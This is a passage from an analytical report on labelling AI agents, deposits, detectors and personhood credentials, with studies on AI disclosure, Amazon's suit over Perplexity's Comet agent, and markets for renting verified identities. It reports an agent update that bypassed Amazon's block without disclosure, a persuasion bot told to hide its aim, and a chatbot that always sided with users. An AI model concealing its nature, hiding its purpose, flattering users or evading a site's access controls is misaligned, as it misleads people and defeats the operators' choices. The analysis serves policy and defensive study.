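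On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the EU's Digital Services Act, including €45 million for the blue tick (EU Law Radar, *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*). The act doesn't require platforms to verify anyone (the Polish regulator UKE, *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA*, 2025), but the Commission found that X had misled people by selling a "verification" badge that did not confirm who the holder was. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US government applied to support X (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

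A badge that anyone can buy shows that the holder expected to gain more from it than it cost. This is evidence of honesty only if honest people gain more from the badge than liars do, and often they gain less. Suppose the forum sold a "trusted reviewer" badge for $3. The hotel owner would buy ten, and ordinary reviewers, who would gain only $2 from a badge, would buy none, so readers would do best to distrust every account that had one.

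### Deposits that honest people get back

Two people can put down the same deposit and end up paying very different amounts. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash designed a deposit for email called the attention bond. Each recipient sets a price for messages from strangers, who must put up that sum before a message arrives. After reading the message, the recipient can keep the money or return it. Once the two know each other, they can write for free.

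Suppose the bond is 50 cents, and a recipient keeps 2% of the bonds from people she is glad to hear from and 90% of those from spammers. Each message then costs the people she is glad to hear from 1 cent on average, and spammers 45 cents. Senders know what their messages are before she reads them, so with a bond, the people with the best information do the sorting. Loder and colleagues show that under some conditions this works better than a perfect filter, because a sender can pay the recipient to read a message she would otherwise have blocked.

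The bond system depends on recipients returning money they could keep. Loder and colleagues think they often would, to encourage a useful contact or because a reputation for keeping bonds would put off people worth hearing from. They acknowledge that a greedy recipient might pretend to be interested in offers just to collect the bonds, and mention sending forfeited bonds to a charity or the government as one remedy. A forum that kept its members' deposits would face the same temptation. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* predicted that a bond system would be a constant source of fraud, and Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, warned that hijacked computers might make it infeasible. A spammer who controlled someone's computer could presumably spend that person's bonds too.

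More recent schemes for AI agents call the deposit a stake. Someone locks up cryptocurrency and loses it if they are caught cheating. ERC-8004, a standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain proposed in August 2025, allows for checkers who put up a stake and then rerun an agent's work to see if they get the same result. Rerunning the work can check a calculation, but it can't show whether a hotel reviewer stayed at the hotel.

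### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a cheat gains G_b and keeps it even if caught, and that the forum catches a share p of cheats and takes their deposit, D. Cheating stops paying when pD is more than G_b. An honest member gains G_h from taking part and has a chance q of losing the deposit by mistake, so they will join as long as qD is less than G_h. The deposit therefore has to satisfy

G_b / p < D < G_h / q.

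A deposit above $10 will deter a cheat who gains $3 and has a 30% chance of being caught. An honest member who gains $1 and has a 1% chance of wrongly losing the deposit will accept one of up to $100. If the forum catches only 3% of cheats, no deposit works, because it would have to be above $100 to deter them. In general, a deposit can work only if p/q, the cheat's chance of losing it divided by the honest member's, is greater than G_b/G_h, the cheat's gain divided by the honest member's. If cheats gain three times as much as honest members, the forum must be more than three times as likely to take a cheat's deposit as an honest member's.

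So a deposit separates the two groups only as well as someone can detect cheating. If the forum kept deposits at random, it would in effect be charging everyone a flat fee.

The table applies the formula to the hotel owner, who gains $5 per agent, and the reviewer, who gains $2. The first two rows use La Gatta and colleagues' results, with the share of people wrongly flagged calculated from their figures. The third uses the October 2026 survey test results for the product that best evaded the tests with a person's help.

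| Detection method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Deposit needed to deter the owner | Most a reviewer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ready-made detector | 60% | About 49% | Over $8.33 | About $4 |
| Retrained detectors plus members' reports | 67.5% | About 10% | Over $7.41 | About $20 |
| Survey tests | About 67% | 2.4% | Over $7.50 | About $83 |

No deposit works with the first detector. The other two methods catch about the same share of agents, but the one that wrongly flags fewer people allows a much wider range of workable deposits. The rates would be different on a real review forum, and an agent as convincing as those on r/ChangeMyView might be caught so rarely that no reviewer would accept the deposit needed.

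Where detection is good enough, a deposit has an advantage over a fine because the forum already holds the money. An anonymous operator abroad can ignore a fine but can't get a forfeited deposit back. Deposits also make new names more expensive, though an honest operator who leaves gets the money back.

### People who cannot spare the money

The same charge is a heavier burden for poorer reviewers. A dollar that one reviewer would not notice may be an hour's pay for another, while the hotel owner can pay it out of the business. Computing puzzles also take longer for poorer people, who tend to have slower phones.

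Refunds answer much of this objection. A $10 deposit, which would deter the owner in the second and third rows of the table, costs a reviewer about 38 cents if they borrow the money for eight weeks at 25% a year. Someone with savings pays almost nothing. But a reviewer who can't raise $10 is still shut out, and the upper limits in the formula are too high for anyone who couldn't easily bear the loss. A 1% chance of losing $100 costs $1 on average, but few people who live from one payday to the next would accept that risk for a $1 gain.

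The forum could also let every member post a few free reviews before requiring a deposit. Nearly all ordinary reviewers would then avoid the deposit, but so would the hotel owner, who could have ten agents post one free review each. To prevent this, the forum would have to set the allowance per person instead of per account. It would then need a way to tell people apart, which charging was meant to make unnecessary.

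It could instead give members a choice between a deposit and a personhood credential. A reviewer with no money to spare could use the credential, and one who distrusts the issuers could pay the deposit. The owner could get one agent in with a credential but would have to risk $10 on each of the other nine.

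## Does an AI label cost or benefit the one who wears it?

The review forum example assumes that an agent earns $1 with an AI label and $3 when readers take it for a person. Both figures are invented, but the size of the real gap determines how strong fines, detectors and deposits need to be. Honest operators will label their agents without any pressure if the gap is close to zero, but even they need a reason to accept the loss if it is large. In some places being an AI is an advantage, which gives people a motive to claim the label falsely.

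Researchers have tried to measure the effect of AI labels since 2019, and their results range from a four-fifths drop in sales to no detectable effect. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether people learned anything new from the label.

### Sales calls and cooperation games

Two studies from 2019 did most to spread the view that labels reduce sales. In one, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot disclosed its identity at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and rated the same bot as less knowledgeable. If a label cut the earnings of the forum's agents by the same proportion, an agent that earned $3 without a label would earn 60 cents with one.

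Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. They told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot, and misled others. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but only as long as participants took them for people. Participants who knew their partner was a bot kept distrusting it, even after many rounds in which it cooperated.

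Both studies predate ChatGPT. At the time, many people would have expected an automated caller to understand very little.

### When people already know

In late July 2026, the week before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a government policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Its instructions were to persuade with facts and hide that it was trying to persuade. A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. The rest saw the same card with the bot's instructions added, including the order to hide its aim.

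Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw the AI label. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Support rose by only 6.3 points among those who read the instructions, who also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it.

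The plain label probably had no effect because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group, including the one without a notice, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Three in ten of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found the same in a more personal setting. They had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on people's trust in the bot or their belief that they were in the right. A second banner, which warned that the bot might agree with them even when they were wrong, lowered trust slightly, but people were just as sure they were right.

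These results suggest that the hotel owner may lose less by admitting to using an AI than by admitting whom it works for. The comparison isn't exact, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants learned the bot's aim and its order to hide that aim at the same time. An operator with nothing to hide might lose less by stating its purpose than the results suggest.

### When the label is news

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale than the other half did, a difference of about 4% of the scale's range. They were also less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it.

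The sample was drawn at random from the adult population, so the survey is better evidence about the general public than most label studies. However, it ran in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The penalty was smaller among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so it may shrink as people become more familiar with the technology.

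*The Transparency Dilemma* (Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues, 2025), a smaller experiment with 207 people, found that readers considered AI a less credible news source regardless of the topic. The label made them less willing to share an article only if it was about politics.

The closest match to the review forum is a 2019 study of Airbnb hosts by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, which Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) summarise in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. People had written every profile, but the researchers presented some as written by AI. Readers trusted those profiles less only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A forum with 800 people and 200 agents is that kind of mixture, so readers there will probably trust an agent less because of its label, while a label on a help-desk bot probably won't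 have that effect.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act waives the disclosure notice where almost everyone would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. Providers would lose nothing by giving notice in those cases, so the duty falls mainly on those who stand to lose something by complying.

### A penalty that reversed

If labelled agents behave well, people may come to prefer them. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a trust game with 675 people. In each round, a "selector" received 10 points and could keep them or give all 10 to one of two candidates. The points given were tripled, and the candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. Some candidates were people and others were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bots returned about 19 points on average and the people about 12.

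Without labels, selectors chose bots and people equally often. They also credited people with the bots' generosity. By the last round of the first study, selectors expected 13.7 points from a human candidate but got 9.7.

In the second study, half of the 300 participants saw an icon showing who was a bot. In the first two rounds, those who invested chose the human 59% of the time, but in the last five of the ten rounds they did so only 42% of the time. The label put the bots at a disadvantage at first but later helped them, in contrast to Ishowo-Oloko's result.

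Three features of the game helped the bots: they really were better partners, selectors saw the result after every round, and all the labelled candidates were equally generous. Hotel guests, by contrast, find out whether a review was honest only after paying for a room. On the forum, the translator's agent and the hotel owner's would carry the same label, so readers misled by one would distrust the other. A label that names the operator would let a good agent keep the credit for its own conduct.

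### The wording of the label

The law leaves operators some freedom over how to describe their AI. Ferraz and Houf (2026) showed in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* that the description can matter more than the fact that it is an AI. Their 1,395 participants bid in a live auction for a prize of 100 points, raising the price by 5 each time. Both bidders had to pay their final bid, but only the higher bidder won the prize. Someone who had bid 95 against 100 would lose 95 by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. Many therefore kept going, and 14.2% of pairs bid more on average than the prize was worth.

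Each pair played 30 rounds. The rival was a person, an AI trained to imitate people or an AI trained to play as well as possible. Ferraz and Houf varied the description of the rival independently of the actual rival. To do this without lying, they sometimes told participants that the rival was equally likely to be either of two types. This let them estimate the effect of each description with the actual rival held fixed. The table compares each description with telling participants only that they faced "an opponent".

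| What people read about their rival | Change in the median closing price, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|
| It is, or may be, a human | +6.7% (95% interval 1.0% to 12.3%) |
| It is, or may be, an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3%, not statistically detectable |
| It is, or may be, "an AI" | −3.2%, not statistically detectable |
| It is, or may be, an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8% (95% interval −15.8% to −1.8%) |

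The change came mostly from bidders who were already ahead. They raised their own bids again more often when they thought they might face a person than when they thought they might face an optimising machine.

A lower price leaves the two bidders with more of the prize between them, so a bidder might want rivals to think it is an optimising machine. The advantage isn't certain, because that description also made it rarer for both bidders to finish in profit. But if the description did help, human bidders would have a reason to use it too. The plain wording that Article 50 calls for, "an AI", made no detectable difference.

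### What labels do for everyone without one

Labels also affect whatever doesn't carry one. When some false news headlines carry a warning, readers assume the others have passed a check. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in a 2020 study of such warnings.

In one of their experiments, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a "false" stamp, participants would consider sharing 16.1% of those, a drop of 13.7 points, and 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, a rise of 6.4 points. If both effects stayed the same however many false headlines were stamped, which is a strong assumption, a platform that stamped fewer than about 32% of them would increase the sharing of false headlines overall.

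Mitrevska and colleagues note that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. But Pennycook and colleagues found that when they also stamped some true headlines as true, sharing of the unstamped false ones dropped to 26.9%, slightly below where it had started.

These figures measure the effects of warnings about falsehood. An AI label is a milder warning, so the boost to unlabelled accounts on the forum is probably smaller. Readers would still be right to trust those accounts somewhat more as honest agents label themselves and leave the unlabelled group.

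The AI agent astral100, which carries a label and names its operator, applies the same worry to its own case in a post. It argues that honest agents make it easier for dishonest ones to hide, and advises people to treat a label as informative but the absence of one as uninformative. This advice is inconsistent, because if a labelled account is more likely than average to be an agent, an unlabelled one must be less likely. The remedy from the headline experiment is more promising. On the forum, it would mean giving badges to accounts that have proved a person runs them.

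The post also warns platforms not to restrict declared agents more than undeclared ones, since that rewards agents for not declaring themselves. Amazon and Perplexity have been disputing a version of this problem for more than a year.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon requires agents in its store to act openly and had not given Comet permission. In August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that bypassed it, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone.

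Amazon holds that a business may choose whom it deals with. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. On this view, a shop can't exercise its right to refuse an agent if it can't tell that it is dealing with one.

Perplexity replies that the assistant is the customer's own tool, much like Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. In its appeal brief, described in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), the company argued that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal statutes to block rival technology that their users choose to install. Perplexity also says Amazon wants to protect its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads, according to Atkins's *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026). If that is right, requiring Comet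 to identify itself to Amazon would in effect exclude it from the site.

Amazon won an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused it within days and overturned it on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the ruling depended on the meaning of "access". Comet, Perplexity's browser, runs on the shopper's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person", so the shopper, who had an account, was the one accessing Amazon's computers. They were also wary of a reading of the law that could make criminals of ordinary users of such tools.

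The court kept its ruling narrow, stating that it was not setting up a new legal regime for AI agents (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's attempt to undo the decision (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

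Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with data from its own servers. The case is back with the lower court. The evening before the filing, Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon's complaints included that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and that agents skip the personalised parts of Amazon's pages.

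Relying on terms of service shifts the legal risk to shoppers, because they agreed to the terms. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's post, worries that people could break such rules without knowing it, but he also sees why the law might back a site with a clear prohibition.

An agent that identifies itself to a shop that refuses such agents loses whatever it could have earned there. On the forum's figures, with a $5 penalty, refusal would raise the share of hidden agents that must be caught to make honesty pay from a quarter to three-eighths. Better detection would help Amazon, and so would a promise to admit identified agents that behave like ordinary customers. Amazon would give up some control over its pages in return for knowing who is visiting. About three weeks after the block, Meta began signing some of Muse's requests, which made the assistant easier for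 a shop to admit or refuse.

### People who claim to be machines

Almost nobody on the review forum would gain by pretending to be an AI, but people on some other platforms can. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, is for AI agents, and people are supposed only to watch. Its appeal to spectators depended on agents writing the posts themselves. The security firm Wiz reported in February that about 17,000 people were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents and that anyone could post as an agent by sending a simple web request. *MIT Technology Review* reported that one widely shared post, about agents wanting a private place to talk, came from a person advertising an app.

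Falsely claiming to be AI agents took these people almost no effort, and it gained them an audience that the same words would not have attracted under a human name. The claim was as easy to make as an agent's claim to be human on the forum, and readers had no better way to check it.

Businesses have made the same false claim for more money. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. He had raised more than $40 million by saying that the app's AI could complete purchases at any online shop. Prosecutors say its automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had said its system removed the need for staff to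 take orders, but most orders still needed human help.

Companies can attract investment by claiming that their service is AI, because software can serve many more customers without a matching increase in staff. Such a claim is easier to police than one made in a Moltbook post, because contracts, payrolls and former employees can provide evidence, and securities law already punishes lying to investors.

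### A test that only agents pass

*aCAPTCHA* surveys platforms built for agents, including Moltbook, none of which check whether their users are agents. Some developers have written reverse CAPTCHAs, which require tasks such as calculating a hash or writing text whose characters add up to a set number. A ten-line script can solve these, so passing shows only that a program was used.

The aCAPTCHA proposal, from March 2026, relies on reading speed instead. The server sends a passage of several hundred words on a subject such as biochemistry, with clues scattered throughout and a tempting wrong conclusion early in the passage. The visitor has 15 seconds to answer a question about it by sending a web request. Two more rounds follow, each available only after a correct answer. The test is meant to exclude people, who read too slowly, and simple scripts, which can't reason about the text.

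The developers ran 20 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which took a median of 7.1 seconds per round. They calculated from published reading and typing speeds that even a fast reader would need about 148 seconds, but no people took the test. Wrong answers ended some of the agent's sessions early, so the trial recorded 47 rounds instead of the 60 that 20 complete sessions would have produced. At least seven of the 20 sessions therefore failed.

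Unlike an ordinary CAPTCHA, this test should get easier to run as AI improves, because models get faster and people don't. But a person can have an agent take the test and then write the posts themselves. Anyone with a subscription to a capable model could do this, with less trouble than hiring a CAPTCHA-solving service. The test can therefore keep out unaided humans, but it would hardly hinder a prankster on Moltbook.

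### Evidence that would settle the size of the penalty

Most of the experiments measured opinions or game choices over a few minutes. Measuring the penalty in a real market would require tracking bookings, sales and replies for months, because Jiang and colleagues saw a penalty turn into a preference within ten rounds.

The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose 5% of a shop's visitors buy something after talking to an unlabelled agent. If a label cut that to 1%, as Luo's results would suggest, about 300 visitors in each group would usually be enough to detect the drop. If the label cut it only to 4.5%, the shop would need about 29,000 in each group. A big retailer has that many visitors, but few academic studies include so many.

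If a platform labelled a random half of the agents on a forum, the unlabelled half would benefit from the labels around them, and the gap between the two halves would measure an operator's incentive to hide that its agent is an AI. To measure how a labelling rule affects honest agents, the platform would have to label every agent on some forums and none on others.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required a notice on AI sales agents inside the European Union but not outside it. Some companies run the same agents in both places, which creates a natural experiment. Comparing how their sales changed after that date inside and outside the EU would give an estimate of the notice's effect, provided the companies had not already labelled their agents everywhere.

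For social feeds, Meta holds the best data, because it can see how a profile's likes and followers change after the "AI-generated profile" label appears. To test the label's effect, it would have to keep its ranking system from treating labelled and unlabelled profiles differently, or the result would mix ranking penalties with the audience's reaction. It could also test several wordings, since "AI-generated" and "AI-generated, paid for by this hotel" may affect likes and followers very differently.

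## Can proof of being human be bought, rented or lent to an agent?

AI labels increase trust in hidden agents, and badges for accounts that have proved a person runs them could undo part of that increase. But a personhood credential shows only that someone once met an issuer's requirements, not that this person is acting now, because any device with the private key can answer a site's challenge, including a server that runs an agent.

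The strength of a credential therefore depends on how much its holder would charge to let someone else use it. If most people would charge hundreds of dollars, the hotel owner is limited to one verified agent. If they would charge only a few dollars, the credential is little more than an entry fee paid to the lender.

### The price of a verified account

The best price data concern a weaker check, the code that a site texts to a new member's phone. Dealers with racks of SIM cards receive the codes and sell them. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, verifying a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia over the year to July 2025. It cost 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices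 in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Prices also vary by platform, from a worldwide average of 10 cents for X to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts with codes they had bought, one big dealer's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If both dealers charged the average American price and gave no refunds for failures, a verified account would cost $1.24 with the first and at most 29 cents with the second.

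World IDs have cost more. In May 2023, when World was still called Worldcoin, a Chinese publication reported that people in China were paying as little as $30 for iris scans of people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere (CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*). In a statement carried by Cryptonewz (2023), the company said people had received incentives to sign up for a World ID that then went to a third party's app. So the Orb had scanned real people, and the buyers got working credentials. The $30 price comes from one 2023 news report, so it is at best a rough guide to what a World ID costs today.

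A buyer can also spread the price of a credential over many sites. An agency that sells fake reviews to 20 hotels for $1 each earns $20 from one account, which doesn't cover a $30 credential. If it used the credential on two forums, it would earn $40, and the forums couldn't detect the reuse because the credential gives each of them a different code.

### Americans who lent their names

Criminal cases show what some people accept for lending a much more valuable identity. In March 2026, an American judge sentenced three men who had let overseas workers, probably North Korean, apply for remote jobs in their names (Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*). The men received the employers' laptops at home and installed software that let the workers use them from abroad. The judge ordered each man to forfeit what the workers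 had earned in his name (The Record's *US soldier sentenced for helping North Korean IT workers*).

| Lender | Least he received | Wages earned in his name | His share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audricus Phagnasay | $3,450 | $681,926 | 0.5% |
| Jason Salazar | $4,500 | $409,876 | 1.1% |
| Alexander Travis | $51,397 | $193,265 | 26.6% |

Workers used Phagnasay's name to get hired at ten companies, so he made about $345 per job. These are only the lenders prosecutors caught, and court records don't include people who refused or held out for more. Still, the identities were real, and Travis and Salazar went in person to drug tests in the workers' place, according to the Justice Department. Both would have passed a check that the right person was present.

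Such a check would do more against identity theft, because the victims would not turn up to help. In a separate scheme, two men used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to place workers at more than 100 companies (Justice Department's *Two US Nationals Sentenced*).

### Idena's puppeteers

The fullest record of rented personhood comes from Idena, a blockchain project whose members had to prove repeatedly that they were unique. Every one to three weeks, they all solved six picture puzzles in the same two minutes, so hardly anyone could maintain more than one account. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that bots failed to create fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. The members were people, and they earned between $2 and $14 per session.

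Idena also had a defence against the sale of accounts. It locked up a fifth of each account's earnings as a deposit. Anyone with the account's key could withdraw the deposit, which closed the account. A seller who still had the key could take a buyer's money and then the deposit, so people had good reason not to buy accounts.

That stopped people from selling accounts but not from renting them out to puppeteers, who held the keys. By May 2022, 23 puppeteers controlled at least 40% of the accounts and almost half of the rewards, and the three largest controlled about 19% of the accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred this from patterns such as grouped accounts making the same transaction at the same time, so they can't tell how many members understood the arrangement. But Nikulin founded Idena and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

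### How long a rented account must survive

Suppose a spammer earns e dollars a day from an account, pays a rent of R for the credential behind it, and keeps it for T days before the site removes it. Renting pays when

e × T > R.

At 10 cents a day and a rent of $5, the account has to survive more than 50 days.

If a site removes a fixed share p of such accounts each day, they last 1/p days on average, so renting is no longer profitable once p is above e/R. With a $5 rent, the site only has to remove 2% of the accounts a day. If an account cost 10 cents, the site would have to remove all of them on the first day. The table uses the Cambridge averages, the hypothetical $5 rent and the 2023 price of a World ID.

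| Cost of a verified account | Days to recover it at 10 cents a day | Daily removals that stop the spammer | Cost of 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (phone code for X) | 1 | 100% | $1,000 |
| $1.02 (phone code for WhatsApp) | 10 | 10% | $10,200 |
| $5 (rented credential) | 50 | 2% | $50,000 |
| $30 (World ID, 2023) | 300 | 0.3% | $300,000 |

Detection and credentials therefore strengthen each other. A detector that finds 2% of accounts a day would hardly deter a spammer who pays 10 cents per account, since the average account would still bring in $5. With a $5 credential but no detection, the spammer would still start to profit on day 51.

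A political campaign doesn't need its accounts to earn 10 cents a day. Suppose it wants 10,000 accounts running for the 30 days before an election, and the site removes 2% of them daily. It would have to replace 200 a day and would need about 15,800 credentials in all. These would cost $79,000 at $5 each, or $474,000 at $30, compared with $1,580 for phone codes. A government or a rich donor could afford any of these sums.

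Finding the people may be harder. World's verified users average about 112,000 per country, so a campaign that needed local credentials would have to recruit one holder in seven. It would have to pay more as it ran out of people willing to lend cheaply, and any lender might expose it. The market for phone-verified fake accounts already shows some of this effect. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where users can see which country a number comes from. Prices on Facebook and Instagram showed no such link, because most readers wouldn't notice that an account posting about an American election was registered in Russia.

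Recruiting thousands of people is possible, though. Idena's 23 operators had roughly 6,000 accounts between them. Some campaigns need far fewer. World IDs for the 52 fake respondents who could have changed the leader in Westwood's polls would cost $1,560 at the 2023 price.

The hotel owner needs only nine more credentials. Buying them at $30 each would cost $270 for a gain of $45. But if the forum requires proof only at sign-up, the owner can ask nine employees to hold up their phones for a minute. An employee who never meant to join the forum loses nothing, because the credential still works everywhere else.

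### Defences and their price in privacy

If a credential requires a new face check each time it is used, a buyer can only rent it, because they have to keep going back to the seller. World began piloting such a check, called Face Auth, in September 2024 to stop sales and thefts (Haig, in *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*). If the forum required a check every week, the spammer's account would earn 70 cents between checks, so a lender who charged a dollar per selfie would make it unprofitable, however poor the forum's detector was. The owner's nine employees, however, would probably take the selfies for free.

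World's white paper, as reproduced in WorldDAO's *World ID*, acknowledges that a phone can't guarantee that it is running the right software or that its camera feed is real, so it reserves face checks for lower-stakes uses and suggests returning to an Orb for more certainty. Face Auth compares the selfie with data on the holder's phone, so the site doesn't need to see a face. But every holder must store face data on a device they might lose, and Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) objects that people cannot change their biometric data once it leaks.

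Limits on each credential work even when the site can't tell who is using it. If a cap on posting halves what a rented account earns, the account has to last 100 days instead of 50 to cover a $5 rent. Such limits reduce privacy, because the site must recognise the credential each time to count its posts, which links all of a member's posts on that site.

A purchased credential is unreliable if the seller can revoke it. Under the rules for World ID 2.0, someone who had lost a credential could return to an Orb as often as every 14 days and get a new one, which cancelled the old one (Worldcoin's *Further Reading*). A seller could do the same, so a buyer who expected that would pay at most $1.40 for two weeks of use at 10 cents a day.

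However, this works only if sites check again after sign-up. A reset also gave the holder a new code on every site. On a forum that checked only once, the hotel owner could have verified one agent, reset the credential and verified the next. Verifying all ten this way would have taken 18 weeks, without borrowing anyone else's credential. World has since rebuilt the system, but any issuer that replaces lost credentials has to guard against this.

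Penalties could deter people from lending their credentials. Phagnasay's forfeiture was almost 200 times what he received, so even a 1 in 200 chance of having to pay it would have offset nearly all of his gain. But he wasn't sentenced until 2026, and the scheme had ended in 2022. Prosecutors could also find him because his name was on the job applications and bank accounts, whereas a personhood credential hides its holder's name from the site. Any system that let police trace a rented credential could also be used to trace a dissident's. A site can still ban the credential's code, but this punishes the lender only if they wanted to use that site.

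Governments can act against dealers without identifying holders. The United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. An American judge sentenced Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to remote workers, to 60 months in prison (Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*). He had managed as many as 871 proxy identities, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty*. A dealer that size is easier to find than 871 separate lenders, but dealers can move abroad, and the hotel owner's employees don't need a dealer.

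### Lending with permission

Some companies now invite people to openly lend agents their proof of being human. World launched a test version of AgentKit in March 2026 (The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). A person verifies once at an Orb, then registers a digital wallet for the agent in a shared list. When the agent visits a site, it signs a challenge with the wallet's key, and the site looks up an anonymous code for the person behind the agent.

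The search company Exa uses this to give each verified person 100 free requests a month, shared among all the agents they back (Exa's *What is AgentKit?*). In June 2026, World sold 500 hats to agents, one per verified person however many agents that person ran, according to Unchained's *World Expands AgentKit as It Bids to Verify the Humans*. The shared list may also reduce privacy, since two sites that look up the same wallet would presumably see the same code and could compare their records.

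Browserbase tells its customers that AgentKit proves "a real human is behind this agent". More exactly, it proves that a verified person registered the wallet. That person may not have read what the agent posts, and may have since given the wallet's key to somebody else. Other products require more, such as the company Token's fingerprint authentication for agents, which Burt (2026) reports on in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*. A fingerprint for each purchase would be much better evidence that the person wanted it, but would make using an agent less convenient.

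Whether open lending preserves the distinction between people and agents depends on what a site needs to know. A shop rationing hats needs to count people, and delegation keeps that count accurate while letting agents do the buying. An auction site also benefits. Adler and colleagues describe a buyer who uses several invented personas to make low offers, so that the seller underestimates an item's value. If the agents' credentials led back to one person, the seller could see that all the offers came from that person.

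On the review forum or a dating site, people want to know whether a person or an agent is speaking. A single "verified human" badge for members and their agents would hide this, so the forum needs a separate mark for an agent with a person behind it. South (2025) argues in *Position* for credentials that record what a person has authorised an agent to do, and for agents to identify themselves openly as AI. But an operator who earns more from an agent that passes for human will use an ordinary credential instead of the agent mark. Adler and colleagues accept that a site would struggle to notice this after sign-up and would need other clues, such as an account active at all hours.

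From March 2021, Idena also let members openly assign their accounts to a pool without giving up their keys. Each pool got one vote, however many accounts it held. By May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts had 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. But rewards were still paid per account, and these pools received 70% of them. The 31 largest pools all showed signs that the operators held members' keys anyway. Open lending limited the operators' power only where the rules treated a pool as a single member. The equivalent on the forum would be to count all of one person's agents as one combined rating in a hotel's average.

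### Measuring what holders would accept

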